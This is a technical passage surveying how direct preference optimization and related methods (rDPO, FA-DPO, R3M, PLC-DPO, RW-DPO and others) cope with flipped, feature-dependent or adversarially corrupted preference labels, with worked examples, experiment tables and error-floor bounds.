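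For several years the noisy-label likelihood seemed to be the weaker method, because a 2023 analysis had proved only a slower rate for it. That result was the original motive for designing an unbiased loss. Weng and colleagues showed that the slower rate came from the earlier analysis. Their proof uses a standard theorem that maximum likelihood learns the distribution of the labels it observes, which here are the recorded ones. Flips shrink every difference between win rates by the factor 1 − 2η, so an error of 1 percentage point in the estimated rate of recorded wins means an error of c points in the true rate. Up to a constant, the bound on the lost reward is then K · c · √(log N / n), the same as their bound for labels that are also corrupted, with α set to zero. The theorem applies to a likelihood with the flip rate built in. Plain DPO uses the likelihood for clean labels, so it remains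 biased however many pairs it has.

This result also extends beyond log-linear policies, to any class that contains the best policy. Chowdhury and colleagues have a theorem for neural policies too, but its bound includes a term that does not vanish with more data. Weng and colleagues get their more general guarantee by using a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy and capping the margins, so the guarantee does not apply to DPO with only the loss replaced. In their small test with GPT-2 large and real safety comparisons, the likelihood and the unbiased loss performed about equally well.

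### Random flips as a privacy mechanism

Much of this theory comes from research on privacy. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response for surveys about sensitive matters. Each respondent uses a randomizing device, hidden from the interviewer, that determines whether they give the true answer or its opposite. A single answer reveals little about the person, but the researcher knows how often the device reverses answers, so they can still calculate the true percentage for the group.

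Privacy software for preference labels uses the same procedure. It keeps the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and reverses it otherwise, where ε is the privacy parameter. This is symmetric noise with

η = 1/(1 + e^ε) and c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Local differential privacy guarantees that no recorded label is more than e^ε times as likely under one true preference as under the other, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. At η = 0.2, e^ε is 4 and ε is 1.39, which is also the largest margin that plain DPO can learn from these labels.

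The distribution of labels is the same whether software or tired annotators reversed them, so theorems about one case hold for the other. Zhou and colleagues obtained their faster rate for rDPO as a result about private labels. Lower bounds, which limit what any method can achieve, also hold in both cases. At η = 0.2, true win rates of 80% and 75% appear in the data as 68% and 65%, and no choice of loss restores the lost contrast. The factor c is therefore unavoidable in general, and both rDPO and the noisy-label likelihood match it.

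Stronger privacy requires more data. At ε = 0.5, the flip rate is 0.38 and the amount of data required under the bounds is about 17 times that for unflipped labels. At ε = 0.1, the flip rate is 0.475 and the amount is about 400 times as large.

### The original experiments with rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on film reviews, with noise that they added themselves. A version of GPT-2 large continued the openings of reviews from the IMDb website, and the goal was to write positive ones. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them, and reversed each label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 training steps the mean rewards were:

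| Method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| Plain DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

SLiC and IPO are alternatives to DPO that use other loss functions and make no correction for flips.

The three DPO methods rank as the formulas predict. Before the flips, every label favoured the review with the higher reward, so the true win rate was 100%, and the flips lowered it to 60%. The target margin is then 0.41 for plain DPO and 0.08 for cDPO, while the target for rDPO is still a 100% win rate. The mean reward measured only sentiment, so it did not penalise a policy for pushing too far. The experiment therefore confirms that rDPO corrects in the right direction, but it was not designed to test whether the method recovers an 80% preference as 80%.

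In two-stage RLHF, the unbiased loss again did best, with a mean reward of 0.94. Here label smoothing (0.87) did better than no correction (0.78). Smoothing shrinks the rewards but also reduces overfitting, and the second stage may be less sensitive to the shrinkage.

A second experiment used Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, without added noise. The true flip rate was unknown, so the researchers tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. They compared each model's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset and reported how much the win rate improved over the starting model. For GPT-2 large, the improvement was 24% with rDPO, 22% with DPO and 18% with cDPO. For Llama-2-7b, it was 51%, 46% and 39%. Both models are now several generations old, and the win rates were reported without margins of error.

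### When the flip rate is unknown or wrong

Every guarantee so far assumes that the developer knows η. If the developer enters a different rate η̂, rDPO divides the lead in the data by 1 − 2η̂ instead of 1 − 2η. In case (a) the true flip rate is 0.2 and the lead is 18 points:

| Assumed flip rate | rDPO estimate of the win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 72.5% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 95% |
| 0.32 | 100% |

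Assuming too low a flip rate removes only part of the bias, so the estimate is still better than plain DPO's. If the assumed rate is too high, the correction exaggerates the preference, and the error grows quickly. Above 0.32, the estimate would exceed 100%, so no finite margin minimizes the loss.

Published noise rates vary enough to allow such mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends values between 0.05 and 0.2 as covering most annotation noise, whereas *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise levels of 20–40%. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since the higher figures include ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. The rate of disagreement between annotators is not a suitable value for η, because annotators can disagree without making errors. If a response has a true win rate of 80%, two careful annotators will disagree about it 32%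 of the time. In a dataset of such pairs with no flips, rDPO with η̂ = 0.32 would estimate a win rate above 100%.

The noisy-label likelihood is a better basis for comparing values of η̂ on held-out data than accuracy or the rDPO loss, because it gives the probability of the same recorded labels for every η̂. Accuracy, which Chowdhury and colleagues used, depends only on which response the model ranks first, so it cannot show whether the margins have the right size. The formula for the rDPO loss changes with η̂, so its values cannot be compared directly. The likelihood can separate flips from upsets if the data include some very one-sided comparisons, where the win rate levels off at 1 − η. For example, if the better response wins only 90% of the time even when the answer is obvious, the flip rate there is about 10%. A single win rate, such as the 68% in case (a), is not enough to separate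 flips from upsets.

Even with the correct average flip rate, a correction can make the estimate worse if labels flip more often in one direction than the other. Qu and colleagues allow the two directions to have different rates. Suppose annotators tend to choose the longer response by mistake, so that 5% of labels flip when they truly prefer the longer response and 35% flip when they prefer the shorter one. If the longer response has a true win rate of 40%, it wins 0.95 × 40% + 0.35 × 60% = 59% of the recorded comparisons. A developer who enters the midpoint of the two rates, 0.2, gets an rDPO estimate of 65%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 59%.

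## What changes when the chance of a flip depends on the comparison?

rDPO and the noisy-label likelihood apply one flip rate to the whole dataset. If each pair i has its own rate ηᵢ, but always below 1/2, the better response still wins most of its recorded comparisons on average, so a model that could fit every comparison separately would rank every pair correctly. Real models have fewer parameters than that, or at least share them between pairs, so errors on one kind of pair can change the ranking of another.

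### Errors that follow a feature

Suppose responses differ only in accuracy and friendliness, and a log-linear policy has one parameter for each. Between equally friendly responses, the more accurate one wins 80% of the time. Between equally accurate responses, the friendlier one wins 60% of the time. The margins are 1.39 and 0.41, so a response that is more accurate but less friendly should win by a margin of 0.98, or 73% of the time.

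Now suppose annotators struggle to check facts. Labels flip at a rate of 0.4 on pairs that differ in accuracy and never on other pairs. Half the training pairs differ only in accuracy and half only in friendliness, so the average flip rate is 0.2.

| Comparison | True win rate | Win rate in the data | Plain DPO margin | rDPO margin (η = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate against less accurate | 80% | 56% | 0.24 | 0.41 |
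| Friendlier against less friendly | 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Accurate and curt against friendly and less accurate | 73% | Not in the data | −0.16 | −0.29 |

The policy prefers the friendly, less accurate response even though every flip rate is below 1/2 and it ranks both kinds of training pair correctly. rDPO makes this mistake larger because it widens both margins. Adding direct comparisons between accuracy and friendliness would help, but if they also had a flip rate of 0.4, they would have to make up about 18% of the data before plain DPO ranked them correctly.

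Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, give a general formula for the error that flips add to the gradient. For a log-linear policy, where a flip shifts the gradient by βv, their formula becomes

gradient bias = β · average of ηᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the feature difference under the correct label. In the example, ηᵢ is high only where vᵢ points towards accuracy, so the flips mainly reduce the weight on accuracy.

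Flip rates can also vary without changing the ranking. Zhu and colleagues consider annotators who err most on close pairs, a pattern that can be written as a win rate of σ(reward gap / T) with T above 1. Such labels follow a Bradley-Terry model in which every reward is divided by T. Plain DPO then learns margins that are all too small by the same factor, so even a log-linear policy keeps the right direction.

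### What a single label can reveal

If each pair has its own flip rate, a dataset of n labels has n unknown flip rates in addition to the policy's parameters. The labels alone cannot determine all of these unknowns, so every method has to assume something about which pairs are likely to be mislabeled.

Even someone who knew the true preferences could not reliably identify every flipped label. If a flip is as likely as a correct record, the best guess about whether a single label was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true margin. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* extends this limit to whole datasets. With 20,000 pairs that all have a margin of 5, the best possible test misjudges about 134 of them on average. The expected number of mistakes falls to one when the margin reaches log 20,000, or about 9.9, where the weaker response wins about once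 in 20,000 comparisons.

If each of n pairs has a margin of at least (1 + ε) log n for some positive ε, the chance of misclassifying any of them is at most n^(−ε), which shrinks to zero as n grows. But if a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some constant, the chance of classifying every pair correctly goes to zero. Preference datasets contain many close pairs, so no method can find all the flips from one label per pair. Several annotations per pair would help, because when the true margin is known, upsets and errors produce different win rates in repeated labels.

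This limit applies to identifying individual flips. A method can learn good preferences without identifying them, as the noisy-label likelihood does when the flip rate is known.

### FA-DPO: predicting the flip rate

Xu and colleagues assume that the flip rate is a simple function of observable features. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses logistic regression:

ηᵢ = σ(ω·hᵢ + ω₀)

The six numbers in hᵢ are the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities, and of the rewards implied by the policy. Training starts with a warm-up period, then alternates between updating ω and the policy with the noisy-label loss. A pair with z = 0 has a gradient weight of 0.5 − ηᵢ. The weight is 0.2 at an estimated flip rate of 0.3 and zero at 0.5, where the pair has no effect. At 0.7 the weight is −0.2, so training favours the response labelled the loser.

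If the flip rates are correct and none equals 1/2, the loss on flipped data has the same minimum as the DPO loss on clean data. A second theorem shows that the estimate of ω converges, but it assumes the policy already predicts the true preferences. Neither theorem covers the usual situation, in which the flip rates and the policy both start out wrong.

FA-DPO's choice of features also prevents it from representing a common bias, the tendency to choose the longer response by mistake. All the differences in hᵢ are absolute values, so a pair has the same flip rate whichever response is truly better. FA-DPO can still represent annotators who make more mistakes when the lengths differ.

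### Corrections based on the margin

Other methods estimate reliability from how strongly the current model disagrees with a label. R3M, short for robust reward modelling, adds an adjustable shift δᵢ to each margin. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, minimize

−log σ(zᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|

where λ sets the price of a shift. For a fixed margin, the best shift is

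δᵢ = max{ log(1/λ − 1) − zᵢ, 0 }

The shift raises any margin below log(1/λ − 1) to that value, which limits the gradient weight to λ. With λ = 0.88, a pair with a margin of −10 has the same weight as one with a margin of −2. Training still moves the model toward the recorded preference, however wrong the label looks.

The theory behind R3M requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so their share has to shrink to zero. The theorem uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1, at which every shift is zero. Its bound therefore applies to ordinary maximum likelihood too, and provides little evidence that the shifts help. It shows that a small number of wrong labels does limited harm even without a correction.

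In experiments, the shifts seem to help. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on labels with several kinds of error, including flips of the pairs with the largest reward gaps. When a quarter of the labels were wrong in this way, the HalfCheetah robot trained with the shifts achieved 21% of the return possible with the true reward, compared with 9% for the standard method. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations above 0.2. On Anthropic's dialogue data without added flips, the DPO version of R3M won 64% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 60% for plain DPO.

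ROPO learns a non-negative weight for each pair, under a constraint on how much of the data to keep. It can discard a suspicious pair but cannot reverse its label, and discarding also removes pairs that are unusual but correct. Its guarantee covers the algorithm's convergence, not the accuracy of the resulting preferences.

PLC-DPO sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, first standardize the margin by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. For the standardized margin t, each state gets a score:

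- clean: log(starting weight) + t/τ₁
- flipped: log(starting weight) − t/τ₁
- tied: log(starting weight) − |t|/τ₂

The temperatures τ₁ and τ₂ control how fast the scores change. Each of the three states has a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. If the starting weights are equal and both temperatures are 1, a pair two standard deviations below the mean gets a weight of 0.96 on the flipped state. The loss then combines ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that pushes the margin towards zero. Early training uses ordinary DPO, and the correction stays weak for pairs where no state clearly dominates.

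Cho and colleagues stress that these weights are not calibrated probabilities. When they flipped 5% of the labels, concentrating on hard pairs, the average weight on the flipped state was already 0.27. Subtracting the mean margin contributes to this problem. If the mean margin is 3, a pair with a margin of 1 has a negative t, which counts as evidence of a flip even though the model agrees with the label.

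### RW-DPO step by step

Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO) gives each pair a weight wᵢ, which stands for 1 − ηᵢ. A weight of 1 means the label is fully reliable, 1/2 means it carries no information, and 0 means training reverses it.

1. Train with plain DPO, with every weight equal to 1.
2. Divide each margin by a measure of the spread of all the margins that extreme values barely affect. Call the result t. Margins grow during training, and without this step a fixed threshold would flag more and more pairs. Unlike PLC-DPO, RW-DPO does not subtract the mean, so a negative t always means that the model disagrees with the label.
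3. Compute the agreement g = 2σ(t) − 1, which runs from −1 to 1.
4. Update each weight. If g is zero or positive, the weight is 1. If g is negative, the new weight is the smaller of 1 and

   [s/(1 + s)] · (1 + |g|)/(2|g|)

The current penalty for lowering the weight further, s, is (e^k − 1)(1 − log w/log w₀), or zero if that is negative, where w is the old weight. In step 5, the algorithm trains the policy with the new weights, using wσ(z) + (1 − w)σ(−z) as the probability of each recorded label, and then returns to step 2.

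The developer chooses two constants. The cut k is the amount of disagreement, in units of the spread, at which the first update begins to reduce the weight. The saturation weight w₀ is the weight below which further reductions add no penalty, so any weight that falls to w₀ or below goes to 0 at the next update.

With k = 1 and w₀ = 0.3, three pairs with fixed margins would develop like this:

| Standardized margin t | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 | Update 5 | Update 6 | Update 7 |
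|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −3 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0 |

The first pair keeps its full weight despite the mild disagreement. The second pair's weight settles at 0.71, as if its flip rate were 0.29. The third pair loses weight, which lowers the penalty for losing more, and this continues until training reverses its label.

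For a linear model, the paper proves that RW-DPO's direction and weights approach the true ones even if a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, a case R3M's theory does not allow. The proof assumes margins that grow faster than log n, a cut that shrinks to zero, and a first DPO fit that points in nearly the right direction. It covers a fixed number of passes and does not show that extra passes improve the direction. None of the tested settings satisfies the main theorem's conditions. An extension covers some settings with a fixed cut, but not the one for language models.

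The requirement on the first fit matters most here, because errors that depend on a feature can violate it. If annotators flip exactly the labels on which some other preference direction disagrees with the true one, they produce the same dataset as careful annotators who hold those other preferences. DPO learns those preferences, and RW-DPO stays close to them because the fitted model agrees with the labels.

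| Method | Effect on a suspected flip | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| FA-DPO | Reduces or reverses its pull | The chosen features predict the flip rate |
| R3M | Limits its pull | Wrong labels are rare |
| ROPO | Discards it | Suspicious pairs are mostly wrong, and the budget is about right |
| PLC-DPO | Mixes the original and reversed labels | A low margin relative to the average is evidence of a flip |
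| RW-DPO | Reduces its pull or reverses it | The first DPO fit points in roughly the right direction |

### Simulations with known flips

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tests these ideas on simulated comparisons from a linear model, where the true parameters are known. It used 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons, 10 or 50 features, and flip rates from 10% to 40%, with 100 repetitions of each setting. One set of flips was random, and another was concentrated on pairs with a high value of a feature unrelated to the true preference. In the second set, a pair two standard deviations above average on that feature was about 55 times as likely to be picked for flipping as an average pair, so the pairs with the highest values had flip rates above 1/2.

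The angle error is the angle between the learned and true parameters, in radians. The relative error also counts mistakes in their size.

| Method | Relative error, random flips | Angle error, random flips | Relative error, feature-dependent flips | Angle error, feature-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |
| Plain DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
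| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| Noisy-label likelihood | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.530 | 0.571 |
| Penalized shift per pair | 0.393 | 0.377 | 0.545 | 0.580 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.377 | 0.536 | 0.577 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.526 | 0.566 |

When flips depend on the features of the comparison, the angle error of DPO and rDPO rises from 22 to about 34 degrees (0.383 to about 0.59 radians). rDPO corrects the size of the parameters but has almost no effect on their direction. RW-DPO has the lowest errors under these flips, but it improves on DPO's angle by only 1.4 degrees, and a likelihood with a single flip rate does nearly as well. At a flip rate of 40%, every method has an angle error of more than 58 degrees.

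The higher angle errors come from skewed features. With bell-shaped features, flips that follow the unrelated feature give responses with more of it about as many wins as they take away, so the direction doesn't change. Real features may not be this symmetric. The simulations also used correctly labelled validation data to choose every method's settings, and a developer would have to pay for that data.

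RW-DPO is better at finding errors on easy pairs. In another simulation, 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong, all on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips but also 15% of the correct labels, so only about a third of its flags were right. Discarding the worst-fitting pairs was about as precise as RW-DPO.

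### Language models with random flips

The same study then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-rated responses. It reversed up to 30% of the labels at random and gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. A separate reward model compared the results with those of DPO trained on the original labels, so 50% means equally good. Each number is an average over three runs:

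| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Mean with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO clearly resist the added flips, but probably not by identifying which pairs were flipped. PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs. RW-DPO directed 26–51% of its correction at flipped pairs, yet achieved the same win rate as PLC-DPO. It detected only about 30% of the flips, and at most half of the pairs it flagged were actually flipped. Its settings also kept every weight above 1/2, so it never reversed a label. Both methods beat plain DPO even without added flips, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from weaker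 training on disputed pairs in general.

The two methods were also worse at predicting held-out preferences. At 30% flips, their accuracy was about 61%, compared with 65% for plain DPO and 67% for cDPO, even though cDPO had the lowest win rate. The best choice of method may therefore depend on whether a developer needs the model to rank responses or write them.

All the added flips in this experiment were random, so a single flip rate describes them exactly. The experiment did not test the methods on errors that depend on a feature, and it did not include FA-DPO or ROPO. Cho and colleagues compared ROPO with PLC-DPO, also using random flips, and found win rates of 57% and 62% against clean-label DPO when 30% of the labels were wrong.

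### Language models with feature-dependent flips

Xu and colleagues did test flips that depend on the pair. They generated a random logistic model of the flip rate, then reversed every label for which it predicted a rate of at least 0.8 and left the others alone. Affected pairs were therefore always wrong. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, another small language model, on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogues with larger differences between the two responses. These are the accuracies on clean test labels:

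| Method | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips | HH_Golden, no flips | HH_Golden, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.2 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 58.6 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 53.9 | 99.2 | 60.9 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 47.7 | 96.8 | 56.8 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 54.1 | 98.8 | 62.0 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 70.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

FA-DPO lost almost no accuracy, while the other methods fell close to chance on UltraFeedback. The advantage also appeared in larger models. With 40% flips, Llama-3.1-8B reached 79% accuracy with FA-DPO and 67% with ROPO, the next best. The generated text sometimes differed less in quality. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, FA-DPO won 70% of comparisons with the starting model, and ROPO won 67%.

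The test suited FA-DPO because the flips came from a logistic model, which is what FA-DPO fits. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but it still used the right kind of model and some of the right inputs. Annotators who make mistakes on particular topics would produce flips that length, log-probability and implied reward might not predict at all.

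## What can be guaranteed when an adversary controls part of the data?

The methods for uneven flip rates all rely on some pattern in the errors, such as a link to response length or to the margin. An adversary can alter the data to break that pattern. A guarantee against adversaries therefore has to hold however the corrupted fraction α of the data is altered, and it leaves some error that remains however much data is collected.

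### The floor for a single comparison

Suppose we want to estimate how often response A beats response B. We have unlimited labels, but a strong adversary can change 10% of them. The adversary can make A's win rate in the dataset 50% whether the true rate is 60% or 40%, by changing 10 of every 100 labels from wins to losses in the first case and from losses to wins in the second. Any estimate from this dataset will therefore be off by at least 10 points in one of the two cases.

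The same argument works for true rates of 50% plus α and 50% minus α, so no method can guarantee an error below α. Simply using the recorded win rate achieves an error of at most α, apart from sampling error, because changing a fraction α of the labels can move the rate by at most α. This α is the error floor, the part of the guaranteed error bound that does not shrink as the developer collects more labels.

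A win rate of 60% for A corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of A, and 40% to the same gap in favour of B. A policy that picks A or B with equal probability loses 0.20 in reward on average in both cases, and any other policy loses more in one of them.

The floor matters more for one-sided comparisons. A recorded rate of 90% is consistent with every true rate from 80% to 100%, so the true margin could be any value from 1.39 upward.

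### Rare comparisons raise the floor

An adversary who can corrupt a fraction α of a dataset can concentrate the corruption on one part of it. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the consequences for offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset of situations, actions and numerical rewards. If the dataset covers d kinds of action, the rarest makes up at most 1/d of the records, so an adversary who targets only that kind can corrupt at least a fraction dα of its records. When α is 1%, the adversary can corrupt at least 20% of the rarest kind's records if there are 20 kinds, and all of them if there are 100.

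The resulting lower bound on lost reward is of order dα times the number of steps in the task, which is 1 for a model that gives a single response. It applies even if the adversary can change only the rewards and never sees the sample. It also applies if the learner chose in advance how to divide the data among the actions. Zhou and colleagues point out that the bound also applies to preference learning, which is at least as hard as learning from rewards because a comparison contains less information.

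The dependence on d is unusual in robust statistics. The lowest achievable error in estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution, for example, does not grow with the number of dimensions. In the construction by Zhang and colleagues, each record gives information about only one of d separate averages, so uncorrupted records of other actions cannot offset corruption in the records of that one.

Coverage measures how exposed the weakest part of a dataset is. For a log-linear policy with feature differences v, the data have uniform coverage ξ if

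average of (u·v)² ≥ ξ for every direction u of length 1

If the feature differences have length at most 1, their average squared components along the d directions sum to at most 1, so ξ cannot exceed 1/d. With uniform coverage, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues has an error floor of order α/ξ. When ξ is 1/d, the floor is of order dα, which matches the lower bound up to factors that depend on the number of steps. If α is greater than ξ, the guarantee is vacuous, because the adversary could control all the data in the weakest direction.

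### Fitting the reward to the best-fitting pairs

Mandal and colleagues extended this work to preferences under strong contamination, with an adversary who can alter responses as well as labels. With uniform coverage, their method has five steps:

1. Divide the pairs at random into three parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate how honest feature differences vary, with an estimator that tolerates corrupted data.
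3. Rescale the feature differences in the second part so that honest ones vary about equally in every direction. Then filter out pairs that make the variation in some direction suspiciously large.
4. Fit the reward to the remaining pairs by trimmed likelihood.
5. Choose a policy for the fitted reward on the third part, using the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues.

Trimmed likelihood looks for the reward parameters θ and the subset of pairs that fit each other best:

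maximize over θ and over subsets S with a share 1 − α of the pairs: the sum over S of log σ(θ·v)

Searching every subset would take far too long, so the algorithm keeps the fraction 1 − α of pairs that the current reward fits best, refits the reward to them, and repeats until a round improves the likelihood by less than α². This may not find the best solution overall, but the proof requires only a point where small changes in θ bring little improvement.

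The filter in step 3 is necessary because trimming selects pairs only by how well they fit the reward. A fake pair with a very large feature difference can change the reward enough that the pair fits well, and trimming then keeps it.

Trimming cannot tell fake labels from upsets either. Suppose the better response wins 80 of 100 honest comparisons and α is 10%. Trimming drops the 10 labels that fit worst, all of them losses:

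| Adversary's change | Recorded win rate | Win rate after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 89% |
| 10 wins become losses | 70% | 78% |
| 10 losses become wins | 90% | 100% |

Trimming removes nearly all of the error in the middle row, but it adds an error of 9 points to clean data and doubles the error in the last row. It is most useful when honest comparisons are very one-sided. If the true rate is 99% and the adversary turns 10 wins into losses, the recorded rate is 89%, and trimming raises it to 98.9%. In this single comparison, trimming has a larger worst-case error than the recorded win rate, though both are of order α.

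### Pessimism about the reward

Preference data rarely have uniform coverage. If the data barely vary in some direction, very different rewards can fit them almost equally well, and the single best-fitting reward may be badly wrong. Mandal and colleagues therefore replace the last step when coverage is weaker. They build a confidence set, which contains every θ whose average log-likelihood on the data is within a tolerance of the trimmed estimate's. For a one-step task, the tolerance is

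6α√d + 2(d/n) · log(n/δ)

where n is the number of pairs and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. However much data the developer has, the set still contains rewards that differ from the truth.

The policy then has to do well under the least favourable reward in the set:

maximize over policies π: the minimum over θ in the set of (average reward of π − average reward of a reference policy)

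Subtracting the reference policy's reward is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Suppose a common kind of response is 0.8 to 1.0 better than the reference under every plausible reward, while a rare kind is between 1 worse and 2 better, depending on the reward. The pessimistic policy chooses the common kind because its worst case is better. An adversary could promote a rare response with a few fake comparisons only if they made every plausible reward favour it.

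Trimming relies on the optimistic assumption that the pairs consistent with one another are uncorrupted, as in the min-min approach of robust statistics. The policy step is pessimistic about the reward, assuming the worst case wherever the data don't determine it.

### Three bounds for three kinds of coverage

The July 2026 version of the paper proves three bounds on the lost reward, all for datasets so large that sampling error no longer matters. The numbers below show only how each bound depends on α, without its other factors:

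| What the data must cover | Order of the floor | α = 1% | α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction (uniform coverage) | α^(1−o(1)) | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
| Every direction in which the target policy differs from a comparison policy (low relative condition number) | α^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| In addition, the target policy's average features (bounded generalized coverage ratio) | α^(1/2) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

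The target policy is the one the learned policy has to match. The notation α^(1−o(1)) means that the floor is almost proportional to α. It is roughly α times e^√(log(1/α)), a factor that grows more slowly than any power of 1/α. At α = 1% the factor is still 8.6, so the bound is only slightly smaller than √α (0.086 versus 0.1).

A relative condition number of 10 means that the target policy's feature differences vary at most 10 times as much as the data's in any direction. The data need not cover directions that are irrelevant to the target policy. The generalized coverage ratio limits how far the target policy's average features lie along directions that the data cover weakly.

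The exponent 1/4 comes from the optimization. To find the least favourable reward, the algorithm needs the slope of the best achievable reward as a function of θ. The robust reinforcement learning routine returns only that reward's value, with an error of order √α, so the algorithm estimates the slope from differences between inexact values. This turns an error f into one of order √f, so the error of order √α becomes one of order α^(1/4). Estimating the slope this way also requires a number of calls to the routine that grows as d⁵/α³, or about 10¹¹ for ten features and α = 1%, before constants. For the third bound, Mandal and colleagues designed a new routine that returns the slope directly, which avoids the second square root.

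These bounds are useful for comparing how fast the floor falls as α decreases. Dividing α by 16 divides a floor of order α^(1/4) by two and one of order √α by four. None of the bounds is a practical estimate of the damage, though. The third, for example, is also multiplied by d^(3/2), which is about 32 for ten features.

### A missing factor in the first bound

Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the 2024 proof of the bound for uniform coverage. The proof has to show that the log-likelihood curves enough to keep the estimate near the truth. The curvature depends on σ(z)σ(−z), where z is the margin. This quantity is at most 1/4 and falls to 0.018 at a margin of 4. The proof needed a lower limit on it but used the upper limit of 1/4, which reversed an inequality. The corrected bound contains the factor 2 + e^B + e^(−B), where B is the largest possible margin.

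The theorem in the July 2026 version multiplies the bound by a factor of this kind, e^(2L), where L is a limit on the length of the feature vectors. The new proof uses a valid lower limit on the curvature. The factor is 7.4 for L = 1 and about 400 for L = 3. The paper's summary of its results treats the factor as a constant and omits it.

The revision resolves the objection only if the reward difference θ·v never exceeds L, as the new proof assumes. In a one-step task, however, the algorithm searches over parameter vectors of length up to √d, for which the difference can be larger. Without the assumption, the exponential factor could also be larger, but the dependence on α would not change.

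### When only the labels can change

An adversary who controls only labels is easier to resist. Each flip shifts a log-linear policy's gradient by the fixed vector βv, so if β‖v‖ is at most 1, flipping a fraction α of the labels shifts the average gradient by at most α. Zhou and colleagues divide this shift by the curvature to find how far the estimate can move. With unlimited data, their argument gives

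error in the parameters ≤ α/(γξ), where γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B))

This bound applies to ordinary maximum likelihood, without filtering or trimming. An earlier method that trims the likelihood has a slightly worse guarantee, of order α log(1/α). Ordinary maximum likelihood also doesn't require knowing α.

Even so, the bound allows large errors. With ten features, the best possible coverage is 0.1. If coverage is at that level and the true parameter vector has length at most 1, so that margins are at most 1, the bound on the parameter error is 0.51 at α = 1%. At α = 2% it exceeds 1, which is no better than the guarantee from ignoring the data and setting every parameter to zero.

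Altered responses are more dangerous than flipped labels because a fake feature vector can be arbitrarily long, whereas a label has only two possible values. A developer who knows the greatest length of an honest feature difference can discard longer ones. Replacing a pair then shifts the total gradient by at most twice the largest shift that flipping a label can cause. But fake responses can still make the data appear to cover a direction that few honest comparisons cover.

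### Label corruption without full coverage

Without uniform coverage, Zhou and colleagues combine the same likelihood with a pessimistic choice of policy and obtain a floor of order √α. This improves on the α^(1/4) that Mandal and colleagues obtain under a similar coverage condition, but it assumes that the adversary cannot alter responses.

Weng and colleagues reduce the floor to order α for data that cover only the target policy. Their method replaces the log loss with a squared loss. If the label is recorded as +1 or −1 and P is the model's probability that the label is +1, the loss is

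(2P − 1 − label)²

The squared loss never exceeds 4, which limits the effect of a wrong label even when the model is not log-linear. It is an open question whether the log loss has a similar guarantee for general policy classes. An earlier analysis of the same squared-loss algorithm gave √α, so the improvement comes from a better proof.

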